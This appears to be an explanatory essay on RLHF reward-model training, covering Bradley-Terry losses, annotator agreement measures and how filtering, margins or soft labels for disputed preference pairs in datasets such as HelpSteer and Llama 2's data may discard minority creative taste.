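# Filtering and down-weighting disputed preference pairs in reward model training, and what it does to creative taste

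## How preference pairs train a reward model and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Developers use many of these preference pairs to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as part of a longer sequence of training stages and its contribution as largely stylistic.

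Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Developers commonly treat this disagreement as a defect in the data and either drop the pair or reduce its influence on the reward model. That seems harmless for an arithmetic question, but it is less clear for a poem, because two careful readers can want different poems, and their split vote may be the only trace of this in the data. The training data may therefore lose information about taste when developers drop or down-weight disputed pairs.

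### One pair, from prompt to policy

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, includes a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Response A opens on a "mumbling pot", and response B opens in a "kitchen-bramble". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives the pair as an example of annotators disagreeing over aesthetic taste.

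According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each MultiPref pair on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle and a slight and a strong preference on either side. Suppose three preferred A and one preferred B. The usual next step is a majority vote, which records only that A beat B. The training data usually omits the strength of each preference too. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, observes that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

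The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. To connect those numbers to votes, developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, gives

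P(A preferred to B) = σ(d), with d = r_A − r_B and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here d is the reward gap. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. A gap of 0 means a predicted 50% chance that a person picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled this approach up to deep reinforcement learning, compares the reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

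Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), where d is now the gap between the chosen response's score and the rejected one's, chosen minus rejected. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so every pair with a hard label pushes its gap upward, strongly when the reward model has the order wrong and weakly once the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

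Last comes the policy, the language model that developers train to earn high reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the quantity that the training maximises:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The first term is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the policy π moves away from the original model ρ. The four annotators' votes affect this step only through r. If the reward model scores the mumbling pot well above the kitchen-bramble, training makes poems like the first more likely for everyone, including readers who share the fourth annotator's taste.

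In two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. With 5,000 human comparisons per task, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time. Both targets were narrow, but the results suggest that the make-up of a fairly small set of pairs can affect style.

### What a majority label loses

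If developers trained on all four votes in the 3–1 example separately, the total loss for the pair would be −3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) = 3/4, a gap of about 1.1. With only the majority label, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum. In practice, the reward model fits thousands of pairs with shared parameters, so no single gap grows to infinity, but the loss still pushes the gap wider. Majority labeling also gives a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote the same record, and a 2–2 vote needs a tie-breaking rule or is dropped.

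The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 75% preference for A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the model as a tractable likelihood for comparisons, not as a claim that human values are literally a single number. But the model can't distinguish a division of taste, in which three quarters of people always prefer A, from a population in which everyone prefers A three times out of four, because both give σ(d) = 0.75.

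Keeping every vote also seems to help less than it should in theory. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority-style labels and on all individual annotations, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 500 from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five annotators score each response for helpfulness. They report that disputed pairs received reward gaps similar to those of agreed pairs with either kind of label. The results looked slightly better for a model trained by regression on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, whose average gap was 1.57 on pairs with a clear agreed winner, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on disputed pairs. But if the gap reflected how settled a judgment is, it should have fallen on the most sharply split pairs, where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and it rose to 1.34.

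A winner-takes-all label also doesn't record whether the rejected response was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so naming one winner would discard another that most judges accepted. *Hidden Consensus* interprets this as evidence of coexisting cultural frames. The 79% figure isn't enough to support that interpretation on its own, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The figure does support the simpler point that a rejected response is often acceptable but ranked second.

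### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing two summaries of a Reddit post agreed with each other 72% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time. Their lower figure does not show weaker agreement, because they were choosing among four options, and guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options but 50% with two.

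Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If raters use all the options equally often, the 72% works out at 0.44 and the 60% at 0.47, so the lower raw figure is the slightly higher agreement. Habits matter as well. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs and pick the longer response half the time have a kappa of 0.40. If each picks the longer response 80% of the time, chance agreement is already 68% and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.06.

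Plain kappa treats all mismatches equally, which is crude when the answers form a scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives a mismatch between positions i and j on a k-point scale the weight (i − j)² / (k − 1)². It equals one minus the ratio of observed to chance-expected weighted disagreement. Suppose two raters judge the same ten pairs, and each answers "A better" four times, "tie" twice and "B better" four times.

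| | Four mild mismatches (a win against a tie) | Four reversals (A against B) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report low agreement on this weighted measure, with 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They also counted disputed pairs, excluding those where every annotator chose a tie or only a slight preference, and found 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

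An agreement coefficient such as kappa describes a dataset and its raters together, and it can't show why raters split on a given pair. It is also a poor way to judge a filter, because dropping disputed pairs raises kappa almost automatically, whether or not the dropped votes were mistakes.

### Error, near-tie and taste

A 3–1 vote on the beans poems could have at least three causes. The fourth annotator may have misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The two poems may be so close in quality that anyone's choice is nearly random. Or the fourth annotator may consistently prefer the sort of poem they chose.

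To account for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This caps any predicted preference at 95%, however large the difference in reward, so a mistaken vote on an obvious pair does little damage. More careful annotators don't remove near-ties, however. Ziegler and colleagues found significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent, especially over similar outputs. In the summarisation work, agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, though discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes.

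The same work offers rough evidence about what caused the disagreement. Taking the most common answer of three labelers, instead of one labeler's answer, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce about the same increase. If each person picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three agrees with one researcher 78% of the time. If all the disagreement had come from pairs where people chose at random, or from an even split in taste, voting would not have raised agreement. The figures carry a few points of uncertainty, so this is suggestive at best. It also may not carry over to creative writing, because a summary can be checked against its source text and a nonsense poem has no source to check.

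The more direct test is to ask the same person again. A careless annotator will usually correct the slip, an annotator facing a near-tie may go either way, and one with a settled taste will repeat the vote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, base their argument on this kind of consistency. They cite survey research in which people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. They also note that repetition can't catch disputes about the instructions. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will each be consistent, even when they disagree with each other. With creative work, the equivalent might be one reader who scores the beans recipe as a recipe and another who scores it as verse.

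*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates logical inconsistencies, which its data pipeline filters out as errors, from subjective disagreement, which its reward model is built to represent. But in the disagreement it describes, the annotators agree on which response is better. Both call one response good, and they differ on whether the other is normal or bad. This definition doesn't cover readers who disagree about which of two poems is better.

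Most preference datasets can't show which pairs are disputed. A dispute is visible only when several people label the same pair, and the summarisation team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. *Whose Gold?* reports that few datasets have several annotators per pair and keep each annotator's label.

### Three practices, and where a filter acts

Developers who have several votes on each pair can discard the disputed pairs. They can also use a margin, which requires a wider reward gap where annotators stated a stronger preference and a narrower one where they barely preferred the winner. Or they can replace a label that treats the win as certain with a soft label, such as the share of votes, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with several public datasets. Discarding pairs and using soft labels go back at least to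 Christiano and colleagues, who left out any pair that the human called incomparable and recorded "equally good" as a target split evenly between the two options.

HelpSteer2's public release leaves out whole samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. The summarisation team tried dropping individual labels instead. For each labeler, they estimated the minimum confidence at which a label would match the researchers' choice 80% of the time, and dropped the labels below it. Reward model accuracy got worse, and leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not help either.

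Developers can filter annotators before collecting any preference data. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI chose its labelers partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. Someone with consistent but unusual taste would tend to do badly on that test, and the disputes that person would have caused never appear in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues instead filtered annotators by whether they were consistent with themselves, a test that the same person could pass. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

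People who work on reward models take roughly three positions on disputed pairs. Some think the labels on these pairs are mostly unreliable, and that a smaller, cleaner dataset trains a better reward model. Others would keep the pairs but give them less weight, because they consider a split vote weak evidence about which response is better. A third group objects to scoring responses on a single scale, and wants the reward model to learn that readers disagree and what they disagree about.

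## The case for discarding disputed pairs

Suppose 55% of readers would pick poem A over poem B. One annotator's vote then has a 45% chance of going against the majority, and a best-of-three vote has about a 43% chance. Either way, the Bradley-Terry loss treats the result as a certain win and widens the reward gap. People who discard disputed pairs think such a label is barely better than a coin toss and not worth training on. They also point out that developers can rarely afford enough votes to find out what a split means.

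One small check supports the view that disputed pairs have less reliable labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used three votes from language models to label each pair of candidate corrections and kept only the pairs with unanimous votes. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where they reached a consensus, the models' label matched it on 24 of 31 kept pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 discarded ones (57.9%). With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. The check also covers only grammar, where people mostly share a standard.

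The budget argument is easier to quantify. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many votes it takes to estimate the true split on one pair to within 10 percentage points. An evenly divided pair needs 97 votes for 95% confidence, and a 70–30 pair needs 28 even for 75% confidence. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, has roughly 160,000 pairs, so collecting 97 votes on each would take over 15 million votes. Even the three to five votes per pair that some datasets collect give a poor estimate of the true split. Four annotators will split 3–1 in favour of the more popular response 35% of the time if the true split is 60–40, and 29% if it is 90–10.

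### How HelpSteer2 filters its annotations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset around this view. Their early trials suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, because noisy scores could make it harder for the model to learn what deserves a high score.

Three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators scored the response, and the team kept the three annotations that agreed most. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average. If each had either three or five, about a fifth of them went to the extra annotators. The vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice. It also removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy and of those who consistently disagreed with others, who could include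 careful annotators with unusual taste.

Finally, the team dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations, which left 10,681 pairs. The budget argument for filtering therefore has to include the cost of filtering itself, since a developer pays for several votes per pair to find the disputes and then discards many of those votes.

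Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and tightened quality control, and to 0.791 after the last step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" rather than error, and they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

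The other attributes give a hint about what each stage removed. The table shows how much each stage added to kappa.

| Attribute | Gain from guidelines and quality control | Gain from dropping high-spread samples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | +0.123 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | +0.194 | +0.012 |

Careless annotators should disagree more on every attribute. The first round of improvements raised agreement on all five, as one would expect if it removed carelessness. The last step raised agreement on helpfulness and on correctness, which tracks helpfulness closely in this dataset, but hardly changed agreement on complexity or verbosity. Annotators of the dropped samples apparently agreed about verbosity about as much as other annotators did. This suggests that they were paying attention and disagreed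 about what was helpful, though some of them may have missed a factual error.

### A small clean dataset against a large noisy one

The main evidence for the finished dataset is a comparison on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on the much larger HH-RLHF.

| RewardBench category | Trained on HelpSteer2 | Trained on HH-RLHF |
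|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.3 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 81.2 |
| Reasoning | 90.7 | 65.6 |
| Overall | 88.8 | 73.9 |

A 15-point lead from less than a tenth of the pairs is a strong result, and developers understandably took it seriously, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. HelpSteer2 also has responses from stronger models, and its reward models learn to predict numerical scores instead of choosing a winner, which the paper credits for part of the gain. The lead also comes from the harder chat, safety and reasoning tests. On ordinary chat, and on older preference test sets that the paper reports separately, the model trained on HH-RLHF did slightly better. Reasoning questions have right answers, so the result fits the view that careful labels help a reward model recognise them, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a reward model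 judges poems.

### What the later HelpSteer rule keeps

HelpSteer2 rates one response at a time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds direct comparisons. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the team wanted annotators to pick a side. An annotator who sees no difference has to choose −1 or +1, or reject both responses as invalid.

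In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale and nearly the same rule for a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. They kept each pair's three closest ratings and excluded the pair if those spanned more than 2 points, because such a spread suggested that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Otherwise, they averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. They publicly released the pairs that rounded to 0 but did not train reward models on them.

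Together, these steps let a pair reach the reward model only if its three kept ratings favour the same response. If the ratings favour different responses, the lowest is −1 or below and the highest is +1 or above, so the spread is at least 2. It is exactly 2 only when every rating is −1 or +1, and those ratings average to plus or minus a third, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped from training. If all three ratings favour the same response, the spread can't exceed 2 and the average can't round to 0.

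| Ratings | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +2, +3 | +1, +2, +3 | Trains as +2 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | Rounds to 0, not used in training |
| +1, +1, −2 | +1, +1, −2 | Spread of 3, excluded |
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | Spread of 4, excluded |
| +1, +1, +1, −2, −2 | +1, +1, +1 | Trains as +1 |

In the last row, two of five annotators preferred the first response, and they felt more strongly about it than the other three did about the second. The average of all five ratings is −0.2, which favours the first response, yet the pair enters training as a unanimous slight win for the second. In the third row, the rule would have excluded the pair if only the first three people had voted. With two more votes, one for each response, the rule includes the pair but removes the disagreement from the data.

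When all five annotators pick a side, the rule keeps the pair unless the choice of the closest three ratings comes down to a tie. At least three annotators must agree on the direction, and three ratings on the same side are never further apart than a mixed set. With three annotators, a single dissenter removes the pair. The rule therefore treats a 3–2 vote as cleaner than a 2–1 vote, although a larger share of annotators dissented in the 3–2 vote. For a study of taste, keeping a 3–2 pair may be worse than removing it, because the reward model learns the majority's choice and gets no information about the minority's.

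HelpSteer2-Preference removed 10% of tasks for exceeding its spread limit, then 22% of the remaining pairs because their ratings averaged to 0, for a total of about 30% of tasks. Roughly two thirds of the removals came in the second step, where the annotators whose ratings were kept all saw only a slight difference. Many of these pairs are probably near-ties, so it is fair to argue that a reward model loses little without them. But annotators with mild, consistent and opposite tastes would give exactly the same ratings.

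In its introduction, HelpSteer3-Preference cites writing an engaging story as an example of why developers need human preference data, because creativity, pace and plot are hard to verify. But disagreement over pace or plot could be enough to make a pair "overly subjective" under the rule, which would then discard the kind of data the dataset was meant to provide.

### Why the final kappa proves little

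In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three closest ratings and applied the spread limit, and to 0.878 after it also dropped the zeros. Nothing was re-rated, so filtering produced the whole increase. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to filtering and partly to stricter recruitment and quality control.

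A figure like that guarantees little, as an extreme case shows. Suppose three annotators click at random among the six options without reading the responses. All three will land on the same side a quarter of the time, and the rule will keep those pairs. In the kept pairs, the average squared difference between two ratings is 4/3. The average expected by chance, given how often each rating appears, is 28/3. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − (4/3)/(28/3), or about 0.86.

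The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that the HelpSteer annotators were not clicking at random. Random clicking would have produced a raw kappa of about 0, and the filter would have removed far more than 30% of the tasks.

Datasets without such a rule show how often annotators can disagree about which response is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on 57.8%, so a unanimity rule would have removed the other 42%. The paper treats the experts' pairwise agreement of 71.4% as a practical limit on how accurately any model trained on their labels could predict them. Advocates of filtering could use the same figure to argue that there is little more to learn from the split pairs, though this follows only if the goal is to predict a single answer for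 everyone.

### Filtering by the reward gap

When each pair has only one label, developers can't count votes, so Lin and colleagues use a reward model to guess which pairs are close. They train it on all the data, compute the size of the reward gap for each pair, which they call the preference difference, and drop the pairs with the smallest gaps. They then train a new reward model on the rest.

They justify this by comparing the loss from a single vote, −log σ(d), with the average loss over many votes, −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where p is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response. The two differ in size by (1 − p)|d|, and Lin and colleagues write the average squared difference over the dataset as

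[Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E(d²).

The first factor is smallest when people favour the chosen response by a large and similar margin on every pair, so the paper recommends keeping pairs with large, similar margins.

The mathematics doesn't quite support that advice. Splitting the error into two factors is valid only if (1 − p)² and d² are uncorrelated, but the paper defines p as σ(d), which makes them correlated. The squared error for one pair is then [dσ(−d)]², which is zero at a gap of 0, where the two losses are equal, and peaks at a gap of about 1.3. So by the paper's own measure, the closest pairs contribute almost no error.

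The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained three small language models on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with the chosen responses in a test set. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won and, in brackets, the share of training pairs kept.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest reward gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
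| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Each subset entry is the best result from several subset sizes, which slightly inflates both subset columns. With 512 comparisons per result, the smallest gain over the full dataset could be partly luck, but the two gains of about 10 points are too large to be explained that way. Dropping 40–60% of the pairs helped on this task.

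It is less clear why filtering helps. The filtered reward models were about as accurate on the test labels as the models trained on random subsets, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy predicted from their own reward gaps. Training on pairs with wide gaps seems to have widened the gaps between the models' own scores without making them better at picking the response that people chose. Similarly, the summarisation team found that dropping low-confidence labels didn't improve accuracy.

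The filter also does little about mistaken labels. It uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction, so it keeps a pair even when the first reward model strongly contradicts the human label. It removes pairs that one reward model considers near-ties. To check that small gaps mean uncertain judgments, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 label 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 was less consistent on pairs with small gaps, but this test measures how often one model changes its answer, so it could miss pairs on which two groups of readers hold firm and opposite views.

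Open Llama 3B did best with 40% of the pairs, the smallest share tested, but the two 7B models got worse again when Lin and colleagues kept fewer than half. They suggest that the remaining labels were so consistent that the reward model learned "a relatively simplified preference". They were training for helpfulness and safety, where a simple preference captures much of what matters. With fiction, a filter could plausibly oversimplify the preference after discarding fewer pairs, though their experiments don't test this.

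### Noise estimates and the taste problem

Advocates of filtering often cite estimates of how many labels in public preference datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, which flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, 47.77% of SHP and 3.58% of the original HelpSteer.

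Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that the predictions contradict strongly enough. This works well when every item has a right answer and most labels are correct. Suppose 70% of readers prefer plain verse, 30% prefer ornate verse, and each pair gets a label from only one reader. About 30% of the labels will contradict the majority preference without being mistakes. Without repeat votes or a record of who voted, the tool can't distinguish those readers from careless ones. If a developer deletes every label that contradicts the majority preference, every remaining label will favor plain verse.

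Pan and colleagues assume that each item has one true preference, which rules out legitimate disagreement. They list "subjective bias" as a cause of noise, along with fatigue and inattention. Their method excludes samples whose labels clash with those of similar text, and they use Cleanlab's noise estimate to decide what share to exclude. It beat the other methods they tried, but they tested it by flipping labels at known rates in datasets with low estimated noise. The results show that the method can recover from artificial mistakes, but not how it affects a minority of annotators with consistent preferences.

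The HH-RLHF figure may also count some correct comparisons as errors. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs in the dataset, which suggests that they labelled each response separately as good or bad. If so, a decent response that lost to a slightly better one would be labelled "bad", and that label could look like an error.

The estimates also don't match other signs of quality. HelpSteer looks very clean at 3.58%, yet when the HelpSteer2 team first collected several scores per response under guidelines taken mostly from HelpSteer, kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. In the same team's RewardBench comparison, Llama 3 70B scored 66.1 when trained on HelpSteer and 73.9 when trained on HH-RLHF. The comparison isn't fair, because HelpSteer is smaller and covers a narrower range of prompts, but the results still make it hard to treat 38.97% as the share of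 HH-RLHF that developers should delete.

Developers can look for unreliable labels without comparing one person with another. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had each British participant rate statements on political questions twice. The team removed participants whose two sets of ratings had a kappa below 0.6, which left 67% of the people in the training data. They also removed pairs of statements that the same person had rated within 1 point of each other on a 7-point scale. Their reward model trained faster and did better in evaluation as a result, even on a test set that excluded only exact ties.

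This is good evidence for part of the case for filtering, because it suggests that near-ties and inconsistent annotators make poor training data. But the team could remove both and still keep the judgments of two people who firmly disagreed. Their reward model also took each person's written opinion as an input, so it could use the disagreement.

### Filtering by model agreement

Some recent pipelines filter labels by their agreement with models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million. Human annotators first verified a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models used those pairs as examples to label more. The team trained reward models on the results and used them to check the remaining labels. If the best reward model gave the recorded winner more than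 a 50% chance, the pair could stay as it was. If not, language models judged it again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

The results are some of the strongest evidence for careful selection. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. The team also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and returned the pairs to the training data, which raised the largest reward model's average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels should not have helped if they had reflected evenly split opinion, so many of them were probably wrong, at least by the standards of those benchmarks.

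Most of those labels, however, didn't come from people. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, and processed the rest in the large automatic stage. The gain from reversing labels is therefore better evidence of errors in machine-made preference data than of disputes between annotators.

Their work on human labels supports improving annotation. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their curation raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools, it raised the score by 3.2. Some apparent disagreement may therefore disappear when annotators can check facts, though a search engine helps less in choosing between two poems. A developer could recover the pairs resolved this way instead of discarding them.

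The Skywork pipeline does not discard a pair just because it is contentious. Language models tag each pair for objectivity and controversiality, and the team uses the tags to keep the data varied and to give annotators suitable guidelines. But the automatic stage keeps a label only if it matches the prediction of a reward model or a group of language models. This stage can therefore drop a label that reflects a minority taste even when nobody has recorded a dispute, and the version that reverses labels could change it to the majority's preference.

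Test sets can go through similar filtering. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models that judge text and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a preferred output. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs an answer key, but its scores then measure only how well a reward model handles pairs with an agreed winner.

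## The case for keeping disputed pairs at lower weight

Suppose 65% of readers prefer rhymed verse to free verse. One reader's vote between a rhymed and an unrhymed poem will go against the majority about a third of the time, so a single pair is weak evidence. But if a developer collects one vote on each of 100 such pairs, there is a more than 99% chance that most votes will favour rhyme. People who keep disputed pairs do so because a reward model can add up many weak preferences in this way, provided that none is given too much weight. A filter that drops every close pair would discard this evidence.

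The strength of a preference also lets a developer infer preferences between pairs that nobody compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, which implies that they prefer B to C. A developer who discards the weak comparison between A and B can't draw that inference.

Developers mostly use margins or soft labels to give weak preferences less influence, and the two have quite different effects on a disputed pair.

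### What a margin does

The margin loss is −log σ(d − m), where d is the reward gap and m is larger for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, the chosen response scored 5 out of 5 and the rejected one scored 2, so m = 3.

The size of the loss's gradient determines how strongly a pair widens its reward gap at each training step. For the margin loss, this is σ(m − d), where m is the margin and d is the reward gap. At a gap of 0, where the reward model scores both responses equally, the gradient is 0.5 for a pair with no margin, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. At a gap of 3, the gradient is only 0.05 for a pair with no margin but still 0.5 for a margin of 3.

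The margin loss reduces the influence of weak pairs only relative to strong ones. The weakest pairs have a margin of m = 0, which gives them the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, while stronger pairs get more influence. The loss still treats the label on a weak pair as certain, so it keeps falling as the reward gap in favor of the preferred response grows.

With a margin, the reward gap also no longer reflects the share of people who prefer a response. Suppose three annotators strongly prefer A, one strongly prefers B, and a developer trains on all four votes with m = 3. The total loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.7, which would normally mean that 98% of people prefer A. Without the margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, which matches the 75% of annotators who preferred A.

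The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, −m log σ(d), comes closer to counting each preference in proportion to its strength. At any given reward gap d, doubling the strength m doubles the gradient, and a strength of 0 removes the pair. The loss still treats every label as certain. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) credit it to the HelpSteer2-Preference team, who found that it worked better than a margin.

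### What a soft label does

With a soft label of q for response A, the loss becomes

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

and its gradient is σ(d) − q. Training widens the gap while the predicted preference for A is below q and narrows it once the prediction is above q. The best gap is log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.62 for a 65% vote and 2.20 for a 90% vote.

| Label | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 3 | Best gap |
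|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win, no margin | 0.50 wider | 0.05 wider | None |
| Certain win, margin of 3 | 0.95 wider | 0.50 wider | None |
| Soft label of 0.90 | 0.40 wider | 0.05 narrower | 2.20 |
| Soft label of 0.65 | 0.15 wider | 0.30 narrower | 0.62 |

A 65% pair initially has less than a third of the effect on the reward model that a certain win has. If other data has made the model overconfident about the pair, training on it lowers that confidence, which a margin can't do.

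Developers who have every vote can get the same result without a special loss by training on each vote separately, as in the earlier 3–1 example. If k of n annotators prefer A, the total loss is n times the loss for a soft label of k/n, so the same gap minimizes both. But if developers send contested pairs to extra annotators, the factor n gives those pairs more weight than the others unless the developers divide each pair's loss by its number of votes.

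Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on one randomly drawn vote has the same expected loss and gradient as training on the full distribution of votes, but the random draw adds noise. For a preference pair, the variance of the gradient is q(1 − q), where q is the share of votes for one response. This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a 90% vote and 0 for a unanimous one, so the noise is greatest on the most disputed pairs.

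### Llama 2's margins

Meta tested margins for its Llama 2 chat models, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLAMA 2*. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded how much better the chosen one was. They could not declare a tie, but they could call their choice "negligibly better/ unsure". Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way.

The team then trained reward models for helpfulness with no margin, a small margin and a large margin, and measured how often each model scored the chosen response higher.

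| Stated strength | Margins (small, large) | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1, 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3, 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3, 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0, 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on pairs where annotators saw a clear difference, but the overall gain was half a point at best, and some of that could be luck. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on the pairs with the weakest preferences.

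The results without a margin are more useful for judging whether weak preferences are evidence. If annotators had chosen at random whenever they saw only a slight difference, no reward model could have predicted their choices more than half the time. The model predicted about 60% of the "slightly better" choices, so those labels contained something it could learn. It predicted only 54.5% of the "unsure" choices, so those labels contained much less. Touvron and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such pairs to annotators' subjectivity and their reliance on "nuanced details". Those details may account for most of the difference between two competent poems.

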